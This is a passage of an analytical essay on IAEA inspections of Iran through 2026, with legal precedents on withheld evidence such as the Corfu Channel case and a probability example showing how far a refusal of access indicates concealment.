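The IAEA concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at an open-air warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran, from 2009 to 2018. Benjamin Netanyahu named the site in a speech to the UN in September 2018. Satellite images showed containers coming and going until that year, and Iran then cleared the site. Inspectors visited in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA still does not know where the containers went.

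Iran said that the site stored detergents, food, cloth, tyres and scrap, and that a tenant had done some minor work on the ground before returning the property to the landlord. It also said that no container had left intact because workers had cut them all up on site, and it showed the IAEA a film of how quickly this could be done. An intact container could have carried its contents to another hiding place, but even if Iran was right that none had left, anything inside the containers must still have gone somewhere.

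Iran blamed sabotage for the particles and said its security services had recently found more clues. Sabotage is conceivable, since people who could steal an archive from one Tehran warehouse could presumably scatter particles in another. However, the IAEA reported particles with the same signature at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, a declared site in Tehran, so a saboteur would have needed uranium that matched an Iranian laboratory's. Iran replied that it had received no information about this match. It also had no footage of an intruder, because it had installed cameras only after the media mentioned the warehouse.

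### Varamin

The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a small undeclared uranium conversion plant at Varamin, near Tehran, until 2003. Conversion is the chemical processing that prepares uranium for enrichment. In late 2003 and early 2004, staff sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and shipped it out. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran classed five of the 13 containers as "essential". The IAEA believes that containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad. Inspectors reached Varamin in 2020, about 16 years after the clean-up, and again found man-made uranium.

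Iran said the plant had extracted sodium sulphate, a common industrial chemical, and had closed in 2004 because it was unprofitable. The IAEA found no trace of sodium sulphate. Iran replied that this did not prove the work had never happened, which is fair, because sodium sulphate dissolves easily and could have washed away over the years. But extracting sodium sulphate would not explain the uranium, which Iran again suggested was the result of sabotage. Iran also complained that the IAEA had linked Varamin to Turquzabad using a single poor satellite image.

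### Marivan

"Marivan" is the explosives test site that the IAEA and Iran argued about in 2015. Iran's note places the site's bunker at Abadeh, in southern Iran, which fits the IAEA's correction that the site was not in the Marivan region. The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also thought Iran had planned a *cold test*, which sets off a complete bomb with ordinary uranium in place of the weapons-grade core. It had no information on whether this test took place.

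Iran demolished support buildings near the test area after the IAEA first raised the site in 2019. Inspectors visited both areas in August 2020 and found man-made uranium, but they could not get into the control bunker, which Iran later demolished too. Iran said the explosions were meant to dispose of old munitions and that scavengers had pulled down an abandoned building for its iron. Iran added that all the debris was still there when the inspectors came, and that the IAEA's head of inspections had agreed this was not sanitisation. The IAEA's 2025 report nonetheless accused Iran of sanitising the site.

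By then the IAEA considered Marivan "no longer outstanding", meaning it had stopped pressing Iran about the site but had not accepted Iran's account of what the site was for. Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA explicitly said the phrase did not mean "resolved".

### Lavisan-Shian

Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, was once a headquarters of the weapons programme. Iran razed it in late 2003 and early 2004. Inspectors went there in June 2004, after the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images of the clearance. The inspectors arrived too late to take useful environmental samples, and Iran would not let them examine the rubble it had taken away. Iran said the city had needed the land for an expressway and that Iran had supplied the legal documents at the time.

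In 2025 the IAEA concluded that on at least two occasions in 2003 workers there had drilled and processed natural uranium metal to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. The IAEA traced the metal to about 10 kilograms that Iran had made at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories without declaring it, and some of that metal is still missing. Iran said there was no discrepancy, because the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. It also said the IAEA had never raised the neutron sources before.

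With no useful samples, the IAEA must have based this conclusion largely on documents and intelligence, the kind of evidence Iran rejects. The IAEA did not seek another visit to Lavisan-Shian in 2019 or 2020 because Iran had cleared the site so thoroughly, taking away the rubble as well as the equipment. Iran also removed the equipment from Varamin, but particles survived there for 16 years.

### The refusal of 2020

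In January 2020 the IAEA asked to enter Varamin and Marivan, and Iran refused for about seven months. Iran was applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the IAEA had a right to ask for access to undeclared places. Iran argued that it did not have to comply because the requests rested on foreign intelligence about old allegations and did not give adequate reasons. In its 2025 note, Iran repeated that the IAEA had supplied no detailed information and had relied on "baseless claims" from Israel. The IAEA (2025) says it did give Iran detailed information about the basis for its questions. Outsiders cannot check which account is right because the exchanges were confidential.

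Iran had reason to distrust information from Israel, which could have forged documents or used a tip to send inspectors into a place it wanted surveyed. But the Additional Protocol does not exclude information because of who supplied it. Such an exclusion would have made the protocol almost useless against hidden sites, because states do not declare them and the evidence for them usually comes from satellites, defectors or rival governments. Inspectors can also test a doubtful tip by taking samples. Any uranium they find in the soil is evidence that does not depend on the documents, although Iran would later say that saboteurs had put it there.

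On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate fully. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, went to Tehran in late August, and the two sides issued a joint statement on the 26th. In it, Iran agreed to give access to both places "voluntarily", and the IAEA said that, based on the information it had at the time, it had no further requests to visit undeclared locations.

This let Iran open the sites without conceding that it had to. In 2025 it still described the visits as a gesture of good faith. The IAEA got its samples, and the particles had survived the delay, but the agency had lost any evidence the demolished buildings might have held. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA has made no complementary access visits in Iran since.

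### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board adopted its finding by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it. The text is in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

News reports disagree about which three places the finding covers. The finding itself mentions only "multiple undeclared locations", but the preamble names Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as places where Iran failed to declare nuclear material and activities. UN News (2025) instead listed Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found particles. The IAEA's report also said that three locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and these were different again:

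| Location | Man-made uranium in samples | Part of the early programme | Undeclared material and activities, according to the Board | Still outstanding in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Yes | No, it stored what was left over | Yes | Yes |
| Varamin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marivan | Yes | Yes | Not named | No |
| Lavisan-Shian | No useful samples | Yes | Yes | No |

The breach was Iran's failure since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" over these places. Inspectors had visited all four by then, so the Board's main complaint can hardly have been about access. It criticised Iran for sanitising locations and for giving explanations that were not technically credible. It told Iran to explain the particles at two locations, to say where the material or contaminated equipment was now, to hand over documents, and to allow access and sampling. A state under safeguards has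 to account for its uranium, and letting inspectors into an empty warehouse does not do that. Blix made much the same point about Iraq in 2003, when he said it was not enough to open doors.

The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. This is much weaker than a finding that Iran was building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stressed that the IAEA had reported no credible indications of a current undeclared programme of the earlier kind.

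The IAEA also complained in its report about how Iran treated the inspectorate. It said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iraqi intelligence had done similar things to UNSCOM. A state that knows the questions in advance can prepare its answers, and perhaps also prepare the building for the inspection. In its note, Iran rejected an unspecified accusation, probably this one, as slander.

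Iran had also withdrawn its approval of several experienced inspectors. It replied that the safeguards agreement gave it this right and that 125 inspectors still worked in the IAEA's Iran office, but that number did not address the IAEA's complaint about lost experience. Iran said openly that it had acted in response to the votes of three European governments and could not fully trust inspectors from those countries. It had a right to object to inspectors, but it was using that right much as Iraq had acted against UNSCOM's American inspectors in 1997.

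### Iran's case against the finding

Iran's main legal argument was that the Board had closed these matters in 2015. Iran had asked for such a permanent closure during the Parchin talks. The argument is not persuasive, because the Board's 2015 decision ended only its consideration of the evidence it had then. The decision did not release Iran from its duty to declare nuclear material, and inspectors found the particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan later.

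Iran had a better complaint about procedure, which was that the IAEA had published several allegations, including those about the neutron sources and the uranium cylinders at Varamin, without first putting them to Iran. If so, the IAEA was criticising Iran for failing to give credible answers while also relying on claims Iran had not had a chance to answer. But this would not affect the questions about the particles, which the IAEA had been asking for years.

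Iran also said that inspectors were still monitoring its declared material and had found no diversion. This was true when it wrote the note, ten days before the attacks.

### Inspectors and bombed facilities

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

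Iran now argues that inspections would help an enemy aim its next strikes or assess its last ones. After a raid, an attacker wants to know which halls survived, which machines still work and where the uranium is, and inspectors would have to find out much the same things. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent usual for weapons. If Iran now tells the IAEA where that uranium is, the IAEA must report on it to its Board, whose members include the United States.

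The state-run newspaper Iran Daily carried this argument in December 2025, warning that whatever inspectors learned would reach the Board and then spread further. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, in the small magazine Savage Minds, reports the blunter Iranian claim that those pressing for inspections during the war want intelligence for more attacks. There is no public proof that inspectors have passed on targets. But Iran can worry about their reports without suspecting them of spying, and its enemies have already bombed the facilities in question. Iran therefore has a stronger security case for keeping inspectors out than Iraq had when it closed a lakeside guesthouse to them.

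The four Western governments leading the case against Iran answered that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out (UK government, 2026). This addresses concerns about collapsed tunnels and radiation, but not about targeting.

Iran has also refused inspections at sites its argument does not cover. The IAEA classed 13 of the 22 declared facilities as undamaged by the attacks of June 2025. Iran allowed some visits to undamaged sites afterwards, but by mid-2026 it was admitting inspectors only to the Bushehr power station. Foreign governments have known for years where the older research reactors and laboratories are, so a routine visit to one of them would give an attacker little new information, unless Iran had moved something there.

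The hardest case is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant shortly before the first attacks, and the IAEA cancelled its planned inspection when the attacks began. The IAEA still does not know the plant's precise location. In February 2026 it offered to review the design in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. This was a reasonable offer, since the review could have gone ahead without a visit to the target. But by June Iran had not accepted, and the IAEA could not confirm even Iran's statement that the plant had been attacked.

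That February the IAEA also saw regular traffic in satellite images of an Isfahan tunnel complex where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to check the contents, but Iran replied only that the complex had been illegally attacked. If Iran was moving the uranium, it may have been protecting it from bombs, just as Iraq could plausibly say in 1998 that it had emptied its palaces because it expected an air strike. Iran could also have been hiding the uranium from inspectors, and nobody could tell which from the traffic.

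### The law and the Cairo agreement

Iran argues that its safeguards agreement was not written for wartime. The Iran Daily article says that Australia's delegate raised the subject of war during the 1970 negotiations. An IAEA representative reportedly answered that the provision under discussion did not formally cover war, but that in practice there was no alternative to reading it as if it did. This anecdote seems to help the IAEA's case at least as much as Iran's.

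The agreement gives Iran no right to suspend, but Article 76 allows tighter limits on access in unusual circumstances, and war surely counts as one. Iran could therefore have asked for delayed visits, fewer photographs or tighter control of reports.

An arrangement roughly like this existed for ten weeks. On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities and material. Iran was also to report on the bombed facilities and the uranium in them. According to Press TV (2025), Araghchi said the agreement addressed Iran's concerns about security and sovereignty. Grossi considered it consistent with the safeguards agreement.

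Iran never carried out the agreement. UN sanctions returned at the end of September, and Iranian officials began calling the deal void. By 12 November Iran had taken no steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board asked Grossi for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, including its locations, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day. The request for locations touched on Iran's fear that its sites would be targeted, but Iran had accepted inspection procedures only ten weeks earlier, after the June attacks, so it must have thought then that the danger was manageable. The return of sanctions and the Board's vote changed Iran's position more than any new discovery about inspectors did.

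In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and contrary to its "essential security considerations". On 28 February the United States and Israel began a new war, which made Iran's claim that safeguards were untenable and impracticable more credible. The IAEA again stopped its work in Iran, though inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June.

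A wider settlement looked possible for a few days that summer. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported Grossi's view that a US-Iran agreement provided for inspections. Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that same week that there were no plans to let inspectors in. They then entered no facility until September.

### The referral of September 2026

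The referral to the Security Council grew out of the older dispute. The IAEA's Statute requires its Board to report non-compliance to the Council, but in June 2025 the Board put this off to give Iran time. It put it off again in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to refer back to its earlier finding and demand information on Iran's declared uranium, but it still did not report Iran to the Council.

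The IAEA board finally reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Al-Monitor (2026) noted that the underlying finding was older than the war and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites. This dispute is easy to confuse with the one over access to the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the closure of the bombed sites. The documents for the Security Council may add to the confusion because, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), they include both the earlier resolutions and Grossi's latest report.

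Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The Western sponsors had the better legal argument, since the Board had already made its finding and the Statute requires it to report such a finding. The objection about politics was stronger, because the Board had postponed a duty it called mandatory for 15 months and the United States, one of the resolution's sponsors, was at war with Iran. The United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers in the week of the vote, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

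Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, called the resolution "dangerous and entirely counterproductive" and said safe access was materially impossible. Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Russia and China can veto any Security Council action, so the referral has so far put little new pressure on Iran. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, calling it "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

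### The positions in November 2026

Grossi softened his approach in a report of 13 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that he asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Inspectors had been to Bushehr in September but nowhere else. The IAEA could no longer conclude that Iran's declared material had stayed in peaceful use, and it had lost track of the enriched uranium 17 months earlier.

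The two sides restated their positions at the Board's meeting on 19 November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi replied that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

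Iranian officials gave several different conditions for letting inspectors back in that month:

- Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).
- Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, said that the war had to end permanently and that Iran's other demands had to be met, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.
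- Hassan Ghashghavi, a spokesman for parliament's security committee, wanted credible guarantees against new attacks. He also told an Iranian news agency that no protocol covered inspections of bombed facilities, according to Al-Manar, the television channel of Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.
- Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of the attacked sites until it condemned the attacks. Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Iran built underground because its facilities were vulnerable, and not to hide anything.

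Ending the threat of attack, or reliably guaranteeing against it, would remove the danger that inspectors' reports might help an attacker bomb sites, but a condemnation would not. Grossi had already told the Board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, and an air force could still use the coordinates in a report if he made a stronger statement. Iran has a real secret to protect, but it is also using access as a bargaining chip, and no procedure for protecting secrets could satisfy that part of its demands.

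## What a refusal of access proves

By November 2026 Iran was keeping inspectors out of almost all its nuclear facilities, and members of the IAEA's Board disagreed about what this showed. When a state refuses access, other governments may draw any of three conclusions:

- The refusal is itself a breach of the state's obligations.
- The inspectors cannot assure anyone that the state is complying.
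- The state is hiding something forbidden.

Each conclusion drawn from a refusal needs its own evidence. To show a breach, a government needs a text giving inspectors a right of access, a request within that right, and a refusal. It does not need to show what was in the building. Iraq broke Resolution 707 when it kept UNSCOM out of security buildings in 1996, even if those buildings held only guard rosters.

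A lack of assurance is easier to establish than wrongdoing because it depends on what the inspectors know. They can lack assurance even if the state has done nothing wrong. A war might give a state good legal grounds for closing a reactor to inspectors, but they still could not say where the fuel was.

Refusing inspectors access to a site is evidence that it contains something forbidden only if states with something forbidden to hide refuse more often than states without. In 2003 many governments took Iraq's long record of obstruction as a sign that it had banned weapons, but it had no stockpiles.

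### Knowledge of the mines in the Corfu Channel

Courts have the same difficulty as inspectors when the accused state controls the evidence. The leading judgment is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 men died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. A former Yugoslav naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships a few days before the explosions, but the Court said that such a serious charge against a state required more certainty than his testimony provided.

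Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not by itself prove that it knew of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, the Court allowed such a state "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences must still leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

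Two sets of facts met this standard. The first was Albania's behaviour. It had watched the channel closely and had fired at British cruisers in May. After the minefield was discovered, it sent the UN two telegrams protesting about British ships, but it neither objected to the mines laid in its own waters nor opened an inquiry.

The Court also relied on the geography. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have been in the area for at least two hours. The Court sent naval experts to the coast, where they ran a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout point on a moonless night. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw it clearly. The Court voted eleven to five to hold Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

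Judge Zoričić, who disagreed, pointed out that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night, and that Albania's new government had no experience of diplomacy. He was right about the weather, and inexperience might explain why Albania held no inquiry, but it hardly explains why Albania complained about the minesweepers and not about the mines.

This reasoning is useful for inspections because the Court asked what an innocent Albania would have done. The Court also said that a state may have to explain an unlawful act on its territory and cannot avoid this by claiming ignorance. Iran similarly had to give some account of how uranium particles got to Turquzabad.

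But the Court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when the Royal Navy swept the channel three weeks after the explosions, against Albania's clearly expressed wishes. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines before the culprits or the Albanian authorities could remove them, and inspectors kept waiting at a gate have the same worry. The Court treated Albania's failure to do its duty only as an extenuating circumstance. Fear that evidence will disappear therefore does not give inspectors a right to enter and collect it, and they need an agreement or a Security Council resolution that grants that right beforehand.

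### The orders that Britain withheld

Britain also refused to produce evidence in the case. Albania claimed that the warships had been on a hostile mission, which would have made their passage through its waters unlawful. The captain of one destroyer had mentioned a document called XCU in his report, and the Court asked for it. Britain withheld it, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about it.

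The Court drew no *adverse inference*, a conclusion against a party because it withheld evidence it controlled. It said it could not draw any conclusions from the refusal "differing from those to which the actual events gave rise". The ships had kept their guns in the normal position and had not fired even after two of them hit mines. The Court found the passage lawful.

Britain eventually opened its files, and Carty (2004) used them in *The Corfu Channel Case* to reconstruct what had happened. XCU, the sailing order for "exercise Corfu", stated that the aim was to test how Albania would react, and it included the possibility of a bombardment lasting an hour or more if Albanian guns opened fire. The orders also contained real secrets, such as radio frequencies and the fact that Britain had photographed Albania's coastal defences from the air.

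These secrets were not the main reason for the refusal. Sir Hartley Shawcross, the Attorney General, at first wanted to hand the orders over, because a refusal might look "even more sinister" than the documents. By the end of October 1948 he thought disclosure would probably cost Britain its damages, and he wrote of "the disagreeable necessity of suppressing evidence". In January 1949 the Admiralty conceded that its security objections were not strong enough to rule out showing the orders to the judges alone. The Lord Chancellor thought honesty required disclosure. The Solicitor General preferred the risk of refusing to "the certain harm of disclosure", and the prime minister, Clement Attlee, decided to refuse.

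British officials also discussed giving the Court a copy with the secret passages blanked out. Because those passages were very short, one proposal was to enlarge the blanks so the deletions would look more substantial.

An adverse inference would have been partly right. A judge would have been correct to conclude that XCU contained something embarrassing, and Britain's own lawyers feared that it would lose them the case. But it would have been wrong to conclude that the squadron had gone to attack Albania, because the orders forbade the ships to fire first. The Court also held that a voyage meant to test Albania's attitude could still be lawful. Carty therefore thinks that Britain probably deceived the Court unnecessarily. People can withhold a document because they mistakenly think it is damning.

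### Redacted minutes and refused loan terms

In 1993 Bosnia went to the same court and accused Serbia of responsibility for genocide. It wanted to see the minutes of the Supreme Defence Council in Belgrade, which might have shown how far Serbia directed the Bosnian Serb forces. Prosecutors at the UN war crimes tribunal had spent two years getting the minutes from Belgrade, according to a press investigation reproduced in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*. The copies available to Bosnia had sections blacked out.

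Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text, and the Court declined. Bosnia's lawyer, Sakib Softic, said in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the Court told his side it already had enough evidence. In 2007 the Court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been an accomplice to it.

In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007), the Court's vice-president pointed out that Article 49 of the Court's Statute lets it call for documents and requires it to take formal note of any refusal. The majority had written only that it "has not failed to note the Applicant's suggestion" that it might draw its own conclusions, and he complained that it then drew none. He thought the Court should have demanded the minutes and, if Serbia still withheld them, either shifted the burden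 of proof or allowed inferences more freely. He quoted *Corfu Channel* in support.

The quotation supports freer inference but gives little support for shifting the burden of proof, since the judges in 1949 had said just before it that territorial control does not shift that burden. Al-Khasawneh could reply that withholding a document is an act, whereas controlling territory is only a fact about a state. The strongest part of his dissent is his criticism of the Court for never demanding the minutes. A demand would have forced Serbia to either produce them or openly defy the Court, and the judges could have learned something from its choice.

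Balkan Witness, a website on the Yugoslav wars, lists later articles claiming that the blacked-out passages confirmed Belgrade's control over Bosnian Serb political and army structures. Those claims come from journalists, not from a court that tested the documents, so they do not prove that the passages would have changed the result. But they make it harder to defend the decision not to ask for the passages.

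The appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) was more willing to accept adverse inferences in *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). Brazil said that Canada's export credit agency had subsidised the sale of regional jets to ASA, an American airline. The panel hearing the case asked for the terms of the loan, and Canada refused because they were confidential business information. Canada had earlier asked for special procedures to protect such information. The panel had adopted them with one change, and Canada then said they were inadequate.

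The appeals body held that Canada had a duty to answer and that a panel may draw an adverse inference when a state refuses. The inference is not a punishment. It is a conclusion about facts, and the other facts in the case have to support it. In this case:

- Nobody had given a reason to think that the loan terms did not exist or were irrelevant.
- Canada did not deny having them.
- The public could not get them anywhere else.
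- The panel had considered Canada's reasons for refusing and rejected them.

The appeals judges said that on these facts they "might well have concluded" that the missing information would have hurt Canada's case. But they left the panel's finding of "not proven" in place, because the panel was entitled to decide that Brazil had not done enough. Brazil could bring a new complaint and ask for the information again.

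This list would be a good checklist for a refused inspection, though its first item is harder to satisfy there. A bank that makes a loan has a record of the terms, but inspectors may suspect that a building holds a missile archive that doesn't exist. The last item matters just as much. The WTO report cites an old claims commission for the rule that a tribunal may count missing evidence against a party when its absence is "unexplained". A claim of military secrecy is an explanation, so somebody has to decide whether it is a good one.

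### How the IAEA Board reaches a finding

The IAEA's Board can act without deciding what a closed building contains. Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, it can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This finding does not accuse the state of moving nuclear material to weapons. In its 2025 resolution on Iran, the Board made this finding in one paragraph and found Iran in non-compliance in another.

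In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of two sites near the Yongbyon nuclear centre, where the agency suspected that waste from the separation was stored. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.

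The Board decided on 25 February 1993 that access to both sites was essential and urgent. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a resolution on 1 April, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found, under Article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that no material had been diverted, but it did not find that the two sites held nuclear waste. It reported the matter to the Security Council.

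The IAEA never got the inspection it had asked for in North Korea. The refusal was enough for a breach because the IAEA's Board had formally declared the access essential. The evidence of concealment came mainly from the mismatch between North Korea's declaration and the samples. The refusal strengthened that evidence, since examining the waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test makes the suspicion look justified, but the country had reprocessed more fuel by then.

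Syria also said it was protecting a military site, but the Board's decision rested on a different breach. Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the destroyed building had been an ordinary military one and the uranium had come from Israeli munitions. It refused to let the inspectors return or visit three other places that the IAEA thought might be connected.

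In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. The Board's resolution of 9 June 2011 found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it and failing to supply the design information. The Board could make a finding about what Syria had hidden because the IAEA had pictures of the building, the particles and information about what Syria had bought. With only the refusals as evidence, the Board could have criticised Syria for not cooperating, but would have had little basis for saying that Syria had built a reactor.

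### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much a refusal should change an observer's estimate of the chance that a state is hiding a violation. In this example, inspectors ask each of 200 states to open a military building. The building hides a violation in 100 of the states and not in the other 100, so the chance of a violation is 50 per cent before any state answers.

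Suppose inspectors request access from 100 violators and 100 innocent states. Violators refuse 90 per cent of the time, and innocent states refuse 60 per cent of the time because they fear spies. The inspectors then receive 150 refusals, 90 of them from violators, so the chance that a refusing state is a violator is 60 per cent. That is only ten points higher than before the refusal, because innocent states also refuse often.

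Now suppose the inspectors offer managed access, with secret equipment covered and no cameras, and this eases the innocent states' fears enough that only 10 of them still refuse. If violators refuse as often as before, 90 of the 100 refusals come from them. A refusal now raises the chance of a violation to 90 per cent.

When inspectors address a state's security worries, they remove the main innocent reason for refusing access. A refusal then becomes stronger evidence of a violation, even though violators behave as they did before. It is therefore in the inspectors' own interest to take those worries seriously. Britain's refusal to show the judges a version of XCU without the secret passages was more suspicious than a refusal to publish the whole order would have been. Canada's refusal was also more suspicious because it came after Canada had got most of the confidentiality rules it had asked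 for.

### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The results depend a good deal on the figures used. The last two columns of this table give the chance of a violation after the state has answered the request for access but before any inspector has looked inside the site.

| Case | Chance before the request | Violators refuse | Innocent states refuse | After a refusal | After an acceptance |
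|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 50% | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Managed access that meets the fear | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Managed access that misses the fear | 50% | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Managed access, little prior suspicion | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Managed access, half the refusing violators clean up and accept | 50% | 45% | 10% | 82% | 38% |
| Managed access, violators refuse as rarely as innocent states | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

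Managed access helps only if it addresses what the state fears. Covering a missile casing with a cloth does not reassure a government that expects an air strike on the building. Since June 2025, Iran has cited fear of attack in refusing access to its bombed sites, so those refusals are weaker evidence of concealment than its refusals at undamaged sites.

The starting figure matters just as much. If inspectors pick a building almost at random, even a refusal of good managed access leaves the odds at about even. They usually pick a building because of a tip, which justifies a higher starting figure. But they must not count the tip again after the refusal, as though the refusal had confirmed the source.

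A violator who has already emptied the building is a more serious problem. In the fifth row, half of the violators who would have refused clean up first and then grant access. A refusal is still fairly strong evidence, with an 82 per cent chance of a violation. But an acceptance now leaves a 38 per cent chance of a violation, up from 10 per cent, so it means little until the inspectors have searched.

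How much the search then helps depends on what kind of evidence the violators had to hide. If those who accept were hiding uranium work, and sampling still catches 60 per cent of them after a clean-up, a clean result would lower the chance of a violation from 38 to about 20 per cent. If they were hiding papers and had burned them all, the inspectors would catch nobody, and a clean result would leave the chance at 38 per cent. If violators always had time to clean up, they might accept more readily than innocent states, and a refusal would then be weak evidence of innocence.

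The example also puts every state into one of two groups, but many refusals protect a discreditable secret other than the one the inspectors are looking for. Iraq's security services had such secrets in 1997, and so did the British government in 1949. Suppose 20 of the 100 innocent states have such a secret and refuse managed access 90 per cent of the time, while the other 80 refuse 10 per cent of the time. The inspectors would then get 26 refusals from innocent states instead of 10, and the chance of a violation after a refusal would fall from 90 to about 78 per cent.

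Repeated refusals are easy to overcount. In an ordinary inspection, three independent refusals would raise the chance of a violation from 50 to about 77 per cent. But if a single order from the president caused all three, the later refusals add almost nothing and the chance stays near 60 per cent. Observers of Iraq in 2002 could list dozens of incidents, but many of them occurred because Iraq was protecting the same few security organisations.

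No court has put a percentage on "no room for reasonable doubt", but 60 per cent is far short of it. Even at 90 per cent, one refusing state in ten would be innocent. That probability may still justify demanding another inspection or withholding a benefit that depends on compliance, since both can be reversed. Before governments accuse a state of hiding a weapon, they should have evidence other than the refusal, such as the samples from North Korea or the test on the Albanian coast.

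## How exemptions came to shield concealment

In most of the disputes in Iraq and Iran, the state that wanted to keep inspectors out also decided whether its reason was good enough. It controlled the building while the argument went on.

| Case | Ground claimed | Who judged the claim | Delay before entry | Site frozen | Found then | Known later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Ghraib barracks, June 1991 | None known | Iraq | Several days | No | Equipment already gone | It was for enriching uranium |
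| Weapons offices, September 1991 | Privacy of staff files | Iraq, until the Security Council objected | None, but four nights before inspectors could leave | No, but inspectors held papers | Bomb design records | A broad, well-funded programme |
| Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992 | Civilian ministry, sovereignty | Iraq, then a negotiated settlement | 23 days | No | Nothing relevant | No proof that the archive was ever there |
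| Security sites, 1996–97 | National security | Iraq | 50 minutes to 17 hours, with several refusals | On paper, from June 1996 | Very little | Security papers and some weapons records, but no stockpiles |
| Presidential sites, 1997–98 | Sovereignty, dignity, fear of bombing | Iraq, until the 1998 memorandum | Six months | No | Mostly empty buildings | No stockpiles |
| Sajud palace, December 2002 | None allowed | The Security Council, in advance | Seven minutes | Yes | No finds announced | No stockpiles |
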